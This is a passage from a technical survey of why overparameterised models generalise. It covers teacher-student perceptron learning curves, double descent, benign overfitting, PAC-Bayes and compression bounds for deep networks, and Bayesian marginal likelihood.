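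Two quantities compete in such a calculation. There are usually far more bad students than good ones, but a bad student is less likely to agree with the teacher on every example. A student with true error $\epsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If about $e^{Ns(\epsilon)}$ students have that error, the expected number of survivors is

$$e^{N[\,s(\epsilon)+\alpha\ln(1-\epsilon)\,]} .$$

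In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996) turned this count into a proven bound for finite model classes. When $N$ is large, almost certainly no students survive at any error level where the exponent is negative. The largest error at which the exponent is zero or positive therefore bounds the error of every student that fits the data. The standard bound for a finite class is weaker because it treats all students with error above $\epsilon$ as if their error were exactly $\epsilon$.

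Their main example is a *perceptron*, a linear classifier whose answer is the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, with every weight either $+1$ or $-1$. If the inputs have no preferred direction, a student's error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by $\pi$. A student that differs from the teacher in a fraction $p$ of its weights has error $\epsilon$, where $p=\sin^2(\pi\epsilon/2)$. Counting the ways to choose those weights gives

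$$s(\epsilon)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At one example per weight, the bound is 50%, which is no better than guessing. It falls to about 43% at 1.2 examples per weight and about 26% just below 1.448. Above 1.448 it is zero, and any student that fits the data is almost certainly the teacher. The bound jumps because very few students are close to the teacher. Near zero error, $s(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^2$, while the data eliminate students at a rate proportional to $\epsilon$. So once the data have eliminated the students with large errors, almost none with small errors remain either.

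For a perceptron with 1,000 binary weights, the limiting calculation puts the jump at about 1,450 examples. The simpler bound, which uses only the total number of students, needs about 34,000, because it has to fall below the 2% error of a student with one wrong weight. For $N$ weights, Haussler and colleagues find that both this bound and the VC bound need about $N^{3/2}$ examples.

The true jump comes even earlier. Similar students tend to survive together, so a few unusual training sets with many survivors can dominate the average number of survivors and make it misleading. Physicists correct for this with the *replica method*, which averages the logarithm of the number of survivors instead. This method puts the jump at 1.245 examples per weight for a random consistent student. It is not rigorous, but Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights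 agree with it.

The number of examples needed to learn a rule can also depend heavily on which rule in the class is the true one. Suppose the true rule requires some subset of $N$ yes-or-no properties, and a coin toss sets each property of an example. If the true rule requires nothing, every example is positive and rules out about half of the remaining properties as requirements. About $\log_2N$ examples are then enough, or ten for 1,000 properties, whereas the VC bound needs on the order of $N$. If the true rule rejects everything, the error bound falls only gradually as examples are added. A bound that applies to the whole class is the same in both cases.

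### The perceptron with continuous weights

When the weights can take any value, some students are arbitrarily close to the teacher, and learning is gradual. The volume of students with error about $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^N$, and each of them fits all $\alpha N$ examples with probability about $e^{-\alpha\epsilon N}$. The product is largest at $\epsilon=1/\alpha$, so the error should fall in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

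The exact calculation lowers the coefficient to about 0.62 for a random consistent student. Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Generalization performance of Bayes optimal classification algorithm for learning a perceptron*, found that the Bayes-optimal error is smaller by a factor approaching $\sqrt2$. The teacher and a random student are both draws from the posterior, so they lie equally far from its centre and, in high dimensions, in perpendicular directions from it. The distance between them is therefore $\sqrt2$ times the distance from either one to the centre, where the Bayes predictor effectively lies.

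In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020), Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues proved formulas for several practical learners on the same problem. The table gives the errors that the large-$\alpha$ formulas predict.

| Learner | Large-$\alpha$ error | 10 examples per weight | 100 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | $0.442/\alpha$ | 4.4% | 0.44% |
| Maximum margin | $0.500/\alpha$ | 5.0% | 0.50% |
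| Random consistent student | $0.62/\alpha$ | 6.2% | 0.62% |
| Least squares | $0.24/\sqrt\alpha$ | 7.6% | 2.4% |

Logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty on large weights did even better than the maximum-margin classifier. Its error was within about 0.001 percentage points of the Bayes-optimal error.

Worst-case bounds look poor by comparison. In *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019), Abbara, Aubin and colleagues calculated the perceptron's Rademacher complexity on these inputs. It stays at its maximum of 1 until the number of examples per weight, $\alpha$, reaches 2, and then falls as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. They conclude that requiring uniform convergence leads to a slow rate, and also find that the margin bound grows with more data, because the margin shrinks too quickly.

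The comparison is a little unfair to the classical theory, because the VC bound for zero training error also falls as $1/\alpha$ apart from a logarithm, as Haussler and colleagues note, although its constants are much larger. A standard version is vacuous at ten examples per weight. At a hundred, it allows an error of about 18%, while a random consistent student has an error of 0.62%. For continuous perceptrons, average-case analysis therefore improves the constants far more than the rate. It also distinguishes between learners that all fit the data.

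Abbara and colleagues looked for a case in which the Rademacher bound is vacuous but students still generalise. They considered a two-layer network in which $K$ perceptrons vote, trained on $\alpha$ examples per input coordinate. Its Rademacher complexity stays at 1 until $\alpha$ reaches about $K\sqrt{\ln K}$, while the error of a random student consistent with the examples falls as $K/\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is well above $K$. These thresholds are close, differing by a factor of about 2.6 for $K=1{,}000$, ignoring constants.

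None of this explains how a model can learn with far more weights than examples. With ten million weights and 50,000 examples, $\alpha$ is 0.005, and the formulas give an error of about 48% even for the Bayes-optimal perceptron. The labels contain too little information to determine ten million unrelated numbers. For an overparameterised model to generalise, the problem must have fewer important unknowns than the model has weights.

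### Double descent

In linear regression, extra parameters can reduce test error on such a problem. Textbooks describe a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as it begins to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal (2019) drew attention to a further pattern, which they called *double descent*. The error can peak where the model only just fits the training data, then fall again as the number of parameters keeps growing. Aubin and colleagues trace observations of the peak in simple models back to around 1990.

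A small example with random features shows both descents. Each label is a linear function of 20 independent inputs, with variance 1, plus noise of variance 0.1. The learner sees only $p$ features, each a random combination of the inputs plus an independent disturbance of equal variance. The disturbance stands in for the nonlinear part of a random network unit. The combinations cover the inputs evenly. The learner fits 100 examples by least squares. If many solutions fit exactly, it takes the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest weights.

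Let $r$ be the part of the signal's variance that the features could not explain even with unlimited data. For $p\ge20$, it equals $20/(20+p)$. Below the peak, the expected squared error on new data is

$$(r+0.1)\times\frac{99}{99-p}.$$

The first factor falls as features are added, while the second grows without limit as $p$ approaches 99. Beyond 100 features, the standard large-sample formulas for minimum-norm regression give the values below.

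| Features | Unexplained variance $r$ | Squared error | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 68 |
| 90 | 0.18 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 0.15 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 16 |

With about 100 features there is essentially one exact fit, and it may need enormous weights to fit every noisy label. With 10,000 features there are many exact fits, and the smallest has modest weights. The larger model's features are also thousands of noisy views of the same 20 inputs, so the disturbances largely average out. Its error of 0.16 is close to the floor of 0.1 set by the label noise.

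The peak can be avoided. On the perceptron task, Aubin and colleagues found that the error of minimum-norm least squares peaks at 50%, no better than guessing, when there is one example per weight, but a suitable penalty on large weights removes the peak. Hinge and logistic losses showed no peak on this task even without a penalty, because a linear boundary can always separate the noise-free data.

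### When fitting noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, supplied the direct analysis of minimum-norm regression on which Negrea and colleagues relied. It makes precise how the inputs must vary for fitted noise to do little harm. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. After setting aside the $k$ strongest directions, one can measure the size of the remaining tail by two *effective ranks*:

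$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the tail consists of $m$ equally weak directions, both ranks equal $m$. If a few directions dominate the tail, both are small. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. For label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the extra error from fitting the noise is then, up to constant factors,

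$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ strong coefficients from $n$ examples. The second is the error from using the tail to fit noise, which is small if the tail has many more effective directions than there are examples. Each training example then has a nearly unique pattern in the weak directions, where the model can store that example's noise. New inputs hardly overlap with these patterns. Overfitting is benign if both terms and $r_0/n$ go to zero. The condition on $r_0/n$ ensures that the model still learns the signal.

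The example with 10,000 features has 20 strong directions and 9,980 weak, equal ones. The formula gives $20/100+100/9{,}980\approx0.21$ times the noise variance, while a more precise value is 0.16. Almost all of this error comes from estimating the 20 strong coefficients.

These conditions are easiest to meet when the number of weak directions grows faster than the number of examples. In a fixed infinite-dimensional space, they are sensitive to how fast the variances fall. Variances that fall as $1/(i\ln^2 i)$ satisfy them, but variances that fall as $1/i^2$ do not. So besides the model being overparameterised, the signal has to lie mainly in the strong directions, and the tail of variances has to be long and flat.

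### Is the parameter count the right axis?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent often comes from changing what "more parameters" means partway along the plot. In one well-known experiment, a single decision tree grows until it fits the data, and further parameters then come from averaging more trees. Growing a tree makes predictions more sensitive to the labels, while averaging makes them less so. The peak in test error occurs at the switch and moves if the switch is made earlier or later. They make similar arguments for boosting, which adds up many small trees, and for linear regression, where features beyond the number of examples improve the directions used for the fit without adding more directions.

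They propose counting *effective parameters* instead. Each method they study predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$. The count is $n$ times the average of $\sum_i w_i(x)^2$ over new inputs, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to noise in the labels. When they plot their double-descent curves against this count, the curves take more traditional shapes.

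The last column of the random-feature table gives this count. It explains the peak, because the error is largest where the model uses about 1,000 effective parameters, and the model with 10,000 features uses only 16. But the count does not determine the error. The models with 20 and 1,000 features both use about 25 effective parameters, yet their errors are 0.75 and 0.19 because the larger set of features describes the inputs better. Curth and colleagues limit their argument to non-neural methods. The right count is less clear for deep networks, whose predictions are not generally weighted sums of this kind.

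### Networks with many hidden units

Regression on fixed features leaves out a neural network's ability to learn its own features. Until recently, exact teacher-student results mainly covered very narrow networks or models that do not learn features in this way. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network whose hidden layer grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. "Near interpolation" means that the number of examples grows as $d^2$, so it is comparable to the number of weights. The same team extended the theory to more layers in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025).

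They find two phases in the learning of a two-layer network. With less data, the Bayes-optimal student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher without identifying the teacher's hidden units. Beyond a critical amount of data, *specialisation* begins: the student's units start to align with the teacher's, beginning with those that affect the output most. In deeper networks, specialisation spreads from the early layers to the later ones, and deeper teachers need more data.

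Learning features can reduce error. In a test with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, Barbier and colleagues compared a network with 11,325 weights to a model with 33,750 fixed random features. The optimally trained network had the lower error with about a third as many parameters. However, they started the search close to the teacher, so the result shows what is possible with the data, not what ordinary training would find. For some teachers, especially those with discrete output weights, the algorithms they tested got stuck before specialising.

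Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, gave the teacher's hidden units unequal importance. If unit $i$ has output weight $v_i$, the labels have noise variance $\Delta$ and the current error is $\varepsilon$, the student can recover that unit only if

$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

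exceeds a threshold that depends on the network's activation function. As the data grow, units cross the threshold one at a time, each with a sudden jump. The number $k_c$ that have crossed it is the teacher's *effective width*, and the error is of order $k_cd/n$. If importance falls as $v_i\propto1/i$, a hundred times more data reveals ten times more units and cuts the error tenfold. Once the student has recovered every unit, the same increase cuts the error a hundredfold.

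This effective width resembles the count of strong directions in benign overfitting, but it depends on the amount of data. It also complicates the generalisation puzzle, because extra width can harm a student that settles on one set of weights. Nguyen and Barbier trained ordinary students with Adam, a standard gradient method, on a teacher with 100 hidden units. The best student had roughly the effective width, and wider ones did worse because they fitted directions that the data could not determine. The Bayes-optimal student, which averages over the posterior, has all 100 units and does not have this problem.

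The calculations behind these results are not fully rigorous, although they agree well with simulations. For three or more layers, the theory also excludes the standard activation functions. More importantly for the puzzle, the results concern networks with about as many examples as weights, whereas the small Inception network had about 33 weights per training image. Barbier and colleagues note that, in the same Gaussian setting, a fully connected network with only about as many examples as inputs does no better than a linear model.

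### Are random teachers anything like real data?

The main objection to all these results is that they assume Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a random network, whereas real photographs and their labels fit neither assumption. The objection to Gaussian inputs is easier to answer. Aubin and colleagues say that their proofs extend to inputs with unequal variances. Barbier and colleagues extended their two-layer theory to correlated inputs and report that it also captures performance on MNIST images. But a teacher network still generates the labels in this framework, so the MNIST test provides little evidence about real labels.

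Barbier and colleagues defend the random teacher on the grounds that networks can approximate almost any function, so learning them should tell us about very general classes of problem. But a large enough network can also represent every random labelling, for which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning. Average-case results depend on how often each function appears, and a distribution over random weights may favour quite different functions from those that nature produces.

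Performance also depends on how well the student matches the teacher. Logistic regression is almost optimal when the teacher is a perceptron, but Aubin and colleagues found that it does very poorly when no linear boundary can separate the teacher's classes. The Bayes-optimal curves assume an even closer match, because the student is given the teacher's architecture, the distribution of its weights and the noise level.

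In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, Martin and Mahoney (2017) nevertheless apply the physicists' picture to deep networks. They suggest that corrupting labels acts like reducing $\alpha$, and that stopping training early acts like raising a temperature. Generalisation could then collapse suddenly when a network crosses from one phase to another. Their model is qualitative, and they warn against using it to make very broad claims about realistic networks. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues do not clearly show such a collapse, since test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

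## How can a prior replace the size of the model class?

The average-case results assume that a known distribution generates the learning problems. One can also use a prior without assuming that it generates the problems. The resulting bounds hold for every data distribution, like the classical ones, but they are tighter for models that the prior weights more heavily.

### A separate allowance for each model

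Consider one model $h$, fixed before anyone sees the data. Its training error is an average of $n$ independent outcomes, each right or wrong, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this average falls far below the true error:

$$\Pr\big[L_{\mathcal D}(h)-L_S(h)>\epsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

A learner chooses its model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every model it might choose. Suppose these form a list, possibly an infinite one, and a prior $P$ gives them weights that add up to at most one. Allow each model a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, set this equal to the right-hand side, and solve for $\epsilon$. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list therefore satisfies

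$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\ \le\ L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

This is the *countable-hypothesis bound*. If $N$ models have equal prior weight, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $\ln N$, and the bound depends on the size of the class. If the weights are unequal, each model has its own penalty, and a model with a large prior weight has a small penalty however many other models are in the class.

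The quantity $\ln(1/P(h))$ is the model's description length in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. For 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is about 0.08 for a 1,000-bit model and 0.26 for a 10,000-bit model. For a model with ten million 32-bit weights, the penalty is 47, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

For a model of about 117,000 bits, the penalty alone reaches 90%, the error of random guessing among ten classes. A plain list of the CIFAR-10 training labels takes about 166,000 bits, so the bound is informative only for models much shorter than the labels they reproduce. The theorem also applies to random labels, where every model's true error is 90%, so with probability at least 95%, no model shorter than about 117,000 bits fits 50,000 random labels perfectly.

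The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a poor prior makes it loose. Wilson points out that the prior need not have generated the true model or even include it. But one must fix the prior before seeing the training data. Otherwise one could put all its weight on whatever model training produced, and the penalty would almost vanish even for a model that had memorised random labels.

One very general choice is the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a model the weight $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. The programs must mark their own endings, which ensures that the weights add up to at most one. If the model fits in a compressed file of $C$ bits, then

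$$\ln\frac1{P(h)}\ \le\ C\ln2+2\ln C .$$

The last term accounts for marking the end of the file. For a 10,000-bit file, it adds only 18 nats to 6,931. Code that does not depend on the training data, such as the network's architecture, can be part of the agreed language and adds nothing to the file's length. To compute the bound, one trains a model by any method, measures its training error and the size of its compressed file, and substitutes both into the formula.

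### What a distribution over models saves

Specifying every weight exactly wastes bits if nearby settings predict equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste by bounding the average error of models drawn from a posterior $Q$. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give the version that David McAllester introduced in 1999. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all posteriors $Q$ satisfy

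$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}L_{\mathcal D}(h)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}},$$

with the KL divergence in nats.

The divergence replaces the description length, and it is smaller because it doesn't count the bits used to choose among the models in $Q$. In the earlier example with 1,024 equally weighted models and 256 survivors, naming one survivor takes 10 bits. But if any survivor will do, a sender can use the choice of survivor to convey another message of 8 bits. Subtracting those 8 bits leaves 2, which is the KL divergence.

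With continuous weights, the posterior must be spread over a range of values, because any exact setting has zero prior probability and would take infinitely many bits to specify. Suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A Gaussian posterior with the same mean has a divergence from the prior of 1.8 nats if its standard deviation is 0.1, 0.3 nats if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 1. A network with ten million weights can therefore have a small total divergence if the data leave the posteriors of most weights close to their priors.

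The proof takes a few lines. Write $G(h)=L_{\mathcal D}(h)-L_S(h)$ for the generalisation gap and choose a number $\lambda>0$ in advance. For each fixed model, the average of $e^{\lambda G(h)}$ over training sets is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n}$, so the average over the prior as well has the same limit. By Markov's inequality, the prior average on the actual training set exceeds this limit by a factor of more than $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Moving from the prior to any posterior then costs exactly one KL divergence, because $\mathbb E_Q[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^f]$ for any function $f$. Taking $f=\lambda G$ gives

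$$\mathbb E_{Q}\,G\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

At the best value of $\lambda$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/2n}$, the same form as the countable-hypothesis penalty. McAllester's version has slightly larger terms because the best $\lambda$ depends on the divergence, which is unknown in advance.

### The first useful bounds for large networks

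Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. The task was to classify handwritten digits as below five or not, using 55,000 MNIST images. They first trained fully connected networks in the usual way until the networks fitted the data almost perfectly.

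They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution around its trained value. Gradient descent adjusted the centres and widths to minimise the sum of the average training loss and a PAC-Bayes penalty. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the network's random starting weights, so the penalty depended on how far training had moved the weights, not on their size. They chose the prior's width from a list fixed in advance and added a small extra penalty for that choice. The errors and bounds below are in per cent.

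| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, stochastic network | Bound | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 5,144 |
| Two of 300 units | 326,000 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 5,791 |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 22.3 | 8,558 |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20.1 | 7,861 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 | vacuous | 201,131 |

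The first network's divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. The best known upper limit on its VC dimension is 26 million. Part of the improvement comes from using a form of the PAC-Bayes bound that is tighter when the training error is near zero. McAllester's version would give about 24% instead of 16.1%. The divergence is nearly forty times as large with random labels, so, unlike Rademacher complexity, it distinguishes a network that has learned from one that has memorised.

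The bounds apply only to a stochastic network, which draws new weights for every prediction, and they are still about five to six times its measured error. They also increase with width, although the test error does not. Dziugaite and Roy report that the originally trained weights lie well inside the posterior's region when the labels are true, but this does not guarantee that the network with those weights generalises. Their posterior also treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent ways in which several weights could change together without raising the error.

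### Compressing image classifiers

Another approach is to train a network that fits in a small file. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used standard compression tools to get the first non-vacuous bounds at that scale. For a network compressed to 358 kilobytes, the bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that a 30-kilobyte network with 90% training accuracy would have a sharp bound. The countable-hypothesis formula would bound that network's error at about 36%, compared with the test error of 30% in the paper's example.

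Lotfi and colleagues went further by training the network in compressed form from the start. They wrote its $D$ weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Aw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ contains only $d$ adjustable numbers, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Only $w$ depends on the data, so only $w$ needs describing. Training also learns a small set of allowed values for the entries of $w$, and a variable-length code uses fewer bits for the common values. A search over $d$ then balances file size against training error, at a cost of a few more bits.

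The best MNIST bound came from a file of 0.38 kilobytes. The table shows bounds on true error, in per cent, for two kinds of prior.

| Dataset | Prior fixed before seeing any training data | Prior based on part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | 40.9 |

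Lotfi and colleagues argue that the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 explains little about generalisation, even though it looks like a nearly complete explanation. They trained a network on one part of the training set, built the prior around that network, and used the rest of the training set to compute the bound. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the second part. But the bound penalises only changes made after the prior was fixed, and making almost none gave the best bound. The result is essentially a test on held-out images. With 10,000 images, such a test bounds the true error to within about 1.2 percentage points of the measured error, whatever the reason for the network's success.

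The 58.2% bound is less impressive but covers all of the learning. It is well below the 90% error of guessing, so the existence of a short network that fits much of CIFAR-10 accounts for some of the generalisation. If the network starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the bound falls to 35.1%. That bound explains only why the network needed few further changes, not how it learned from ImageNet.

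These bounds also depend on the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% at every value of $d$. They also compared a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron with 500,000 weights each. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolution uses, reversed the order. Training on all the images at once instead of in random batches barely changed the bounds (75.3% versus 74.7% for one CIFAR-10 network). The explanation therefore does not require random noise in gradient descent, although the noise may still help.

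The method is limited on large datasets. On ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues compressed the network to a file of about 46 kilobytes, but the bound on its error rate fell only to about 94%. The file's size adds roughly 32 percentage points, so most of the bound must come from the compressed network's training errors. The method also favours networks with fewer weights, although larger ones often predict better in practice. Each bound applies to a network trained to be compressible, not to the one a practitioner would normally use. Later work extends the approach to language models with billions of weights.

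### Bounds for networks left unmodified

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) aims to remove that last limitation. It divides the space of images into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. Its bound adds a penalty based on these counts to the training error. For 30 publicly available ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights, the bounds are between 40% and 56% when the regions are placed randomly, and between 30% and 46% when they are based on the ImageNet validation images.

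With random regions, the penalty is 36.7 points for every network, so the bounds rank the networks only by training error. The network with the lowest bound, 40.1%, has a test error of 20.3%, while another with a bound of 42.2% has a test error of 11.8%.

A more serious problem is that the theorem cannot be correct as stated. It is supposed to hold for any model, even one that depends on the training set, and requires only independent examples and a bounded loss. But Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on ImageNet with random labels to a training error of 4.8%. On the same images, the formula would put its true error at no more than about 41.5%, although the true error was 99.9%. An unlucky sample cannot explain this, because networks routinely memorise random labels. The mistake is probably in a step of the proof that treats the model as fixed while averaging over training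 sets, which is not valid for a model chosen using the training set.

### Marginal likelihood

Bayesian statistics has its own way of using a prior to judge a class of models. The *marginal likelihood* is the probability that the class gives to the training data $S$ when one draws the weights $w$ from the prior:

$$p(S)=\int p(S\mid w)\,P(w)\,dw .$$

Suppose ten coin tosses give five heads and five tails in a particular order. A model that assumes a fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A model with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, gives it 1/2,772. The second model fits just as well at its best setting, since it includes the fair coin, but its marginal likelihood is lower because it puts more of its probability on lopsided sequences. If all ten tosses come up heads, the first model still gives 1/1,024 and the second gives 1/11. A class that allows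 many datasets cannot give a high probability to each, so the marginal likelihood favours the most restrictive class that fits. People often call this a Bayesian Occam's razor.

The marginal likelihood also splits into successive predictions:

$$p(S)=\prod_{i=1}^n p(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}),$$

where $z_i$ is the $i$th example. For ten heads, the flexible coin model predicts the first with probability 1/2, the second with 2/3, the third with 3/4 and so on, and the product is 1/11. The marginal likelihood therefore rewards a class that predicts well at every stage of learning, starting from no data at all. Its negative logarithm in base two is the number of bits needed to send the data using these predictions.

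Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, connect this quantity to PAC-Bayes bounds. They measure loss by $-\ln p(z\mid w)$, called *log loss*, which is large when a model gives a low probability to what happened. Let $\hat\ell(w)$ be the average log loss on the training set. For any posterior $Q$,

$$n\,\mathbb E_{Q}\,\hat\ell(w)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\ =\ -\ln p(S)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_S),$$

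where $P_S$ is the posterior given by Bayes's rule. The left-hand side is what certain PAC-Bayes bounds tell us to minimise. The last term on the right is zero if $Q=P_S$ and positive otherwise. So the Bayesian posterior minimises the bound, and the minimum depends on the data only through the marginal likelihood. A class with a higher marginal likelihood has a better guarantee.

The link between PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian inference holds only under certain conditions. The simplest PAC-Bayes theorems require a bounded loss, but log loss is rarely bounded, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes. Germain and colleagues extend the theory to some unbounded losses, but the bound that the Bayesian posterior minimises then contains a constant that does not shrink as the data grow. For bounded losses, they also give a bound in which the corresponding term does shrink,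 but the posterior that minimises that bound gives the data less weight than Bayes's rule does.

For classification without noise, one can avoid log loss. Let $P$ be a prior over functions, and let $Q$ be the same prior restricted to functions that fit all the training labels. The marginal likelihood is then $P_{\text{fit}}$, the prior probability of fitting the labels, and the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P_{\text{fit}})$. Since the training error is zero, the sharper PAC-Bayes bound for the average true error $L$ becomes

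$$-\ln(1-L)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/P_{\text{fit}})+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

If the functions that fit 50,000 labels have a total prior weight of $2^{-10{,}000}$, their average error is at most about 13%. This is half the penalty calculated earlier for a single 10,000-bit model.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested a bound of this kind in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound was non-vacuous and tracked how error varied with dataset, architecture and training set size. Working with functions helps because very different weight settings can give the same function, whereas a Gaussian posterior around one setting covers only nearby settings. The bound did not capture the effect of network width or the choice of optimiser, and evaluating it requires approximations whose accuracy is uncertain.

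### Random labels and a very flexible polynomial

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, use the marginal likelihood to reinterpret the random-label experiment. They distinguish a model's *support*, the datasets it can fit, from its *inductive bias*, how it distributes prior probability among those datasets. A model's ability to fit random labels shows that its support is large, but not what its inductive bias is.

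Gaussian processes and neural networks can both fit altered CIFAR-10 labels perfectly. But as Wilson and Izmailov altered more of the labels, the estimated marginal likelihood fell, for a Gaussian process on two of the classes and for a neural network. The priors therefore allowed random labels but gave them less probability than the true ones. The network's estimate relies on a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one good setting of the weights and can be inaccurate.

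A polynomial shows how a model can have many parameters without being inclined to overfit. Wilson and Izmailov ask which polynomial one should fit to monthly airline passenger numbers: a straight line, a cubic or one of degree 10,000. They choose the last, because the truth is unlikely to be a line or a cubic, provided the prior on the coefficients is sensible. Wilson suggests minimising

$$-\ln p(y\mid w)+\sum_{j=0}^{J}\gamma^{j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

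where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. The second term is equivalent to a Gaussian prior whose variance falls by a factor of $\gamma$ with each power. If the points lie on a straight line, many high-degree polynomials fit them exactly, but the line has the lowest penalty. If the data do need higher powers, the model can still use them.

The number of coefficients hardly matters under this prior. Suppose the constant term has variance 1 and $\gamma=2$. At $x=1$, the variances of the terms add up to less than 2, even with 10,000 terms. If every coefficient had variance 1 instead, a random polynomial of degree 10,000 would typically take values around $\pm100$ at $x=1$, and smooth data near zero would be very improbable.

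Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised ones of degrees 2 and 15 on three regression problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both others at every sample size. Wilson also uses this example to correct a well-known textbook demonstration in which the marginal likelihood is highest for a polynomial of intermediate degree. This happens because the demonstration gives every coefficient the same prior variance. If the variances fell quickly enough for higher-order coefficients, the marginal likelihood could be highest for an arbitrarily high degree.

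### When marginal likelihood ranks models wrongly

The marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicted the training data, while generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, show that the two can favour different models.

They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, in which the higher frequencies tended to be weaker. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only three, giving every coefficient the same prior variance. The larger model fitted the true function much better and predicted better once it had seen about 50 points. Yet the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, which favoured the worse model by a factor of about 65 billion. The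 smaller model had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points.

The split into successive predictions explains why. The larger model's first predictions were very poor because its prior allowed for strong high-frequency waves. These early losses remain in the total, although they don't affect the final model's accuracy. A model whose prior shrinks the higher frequencies, as in the polynomial example, predicts well at all sample sizes.

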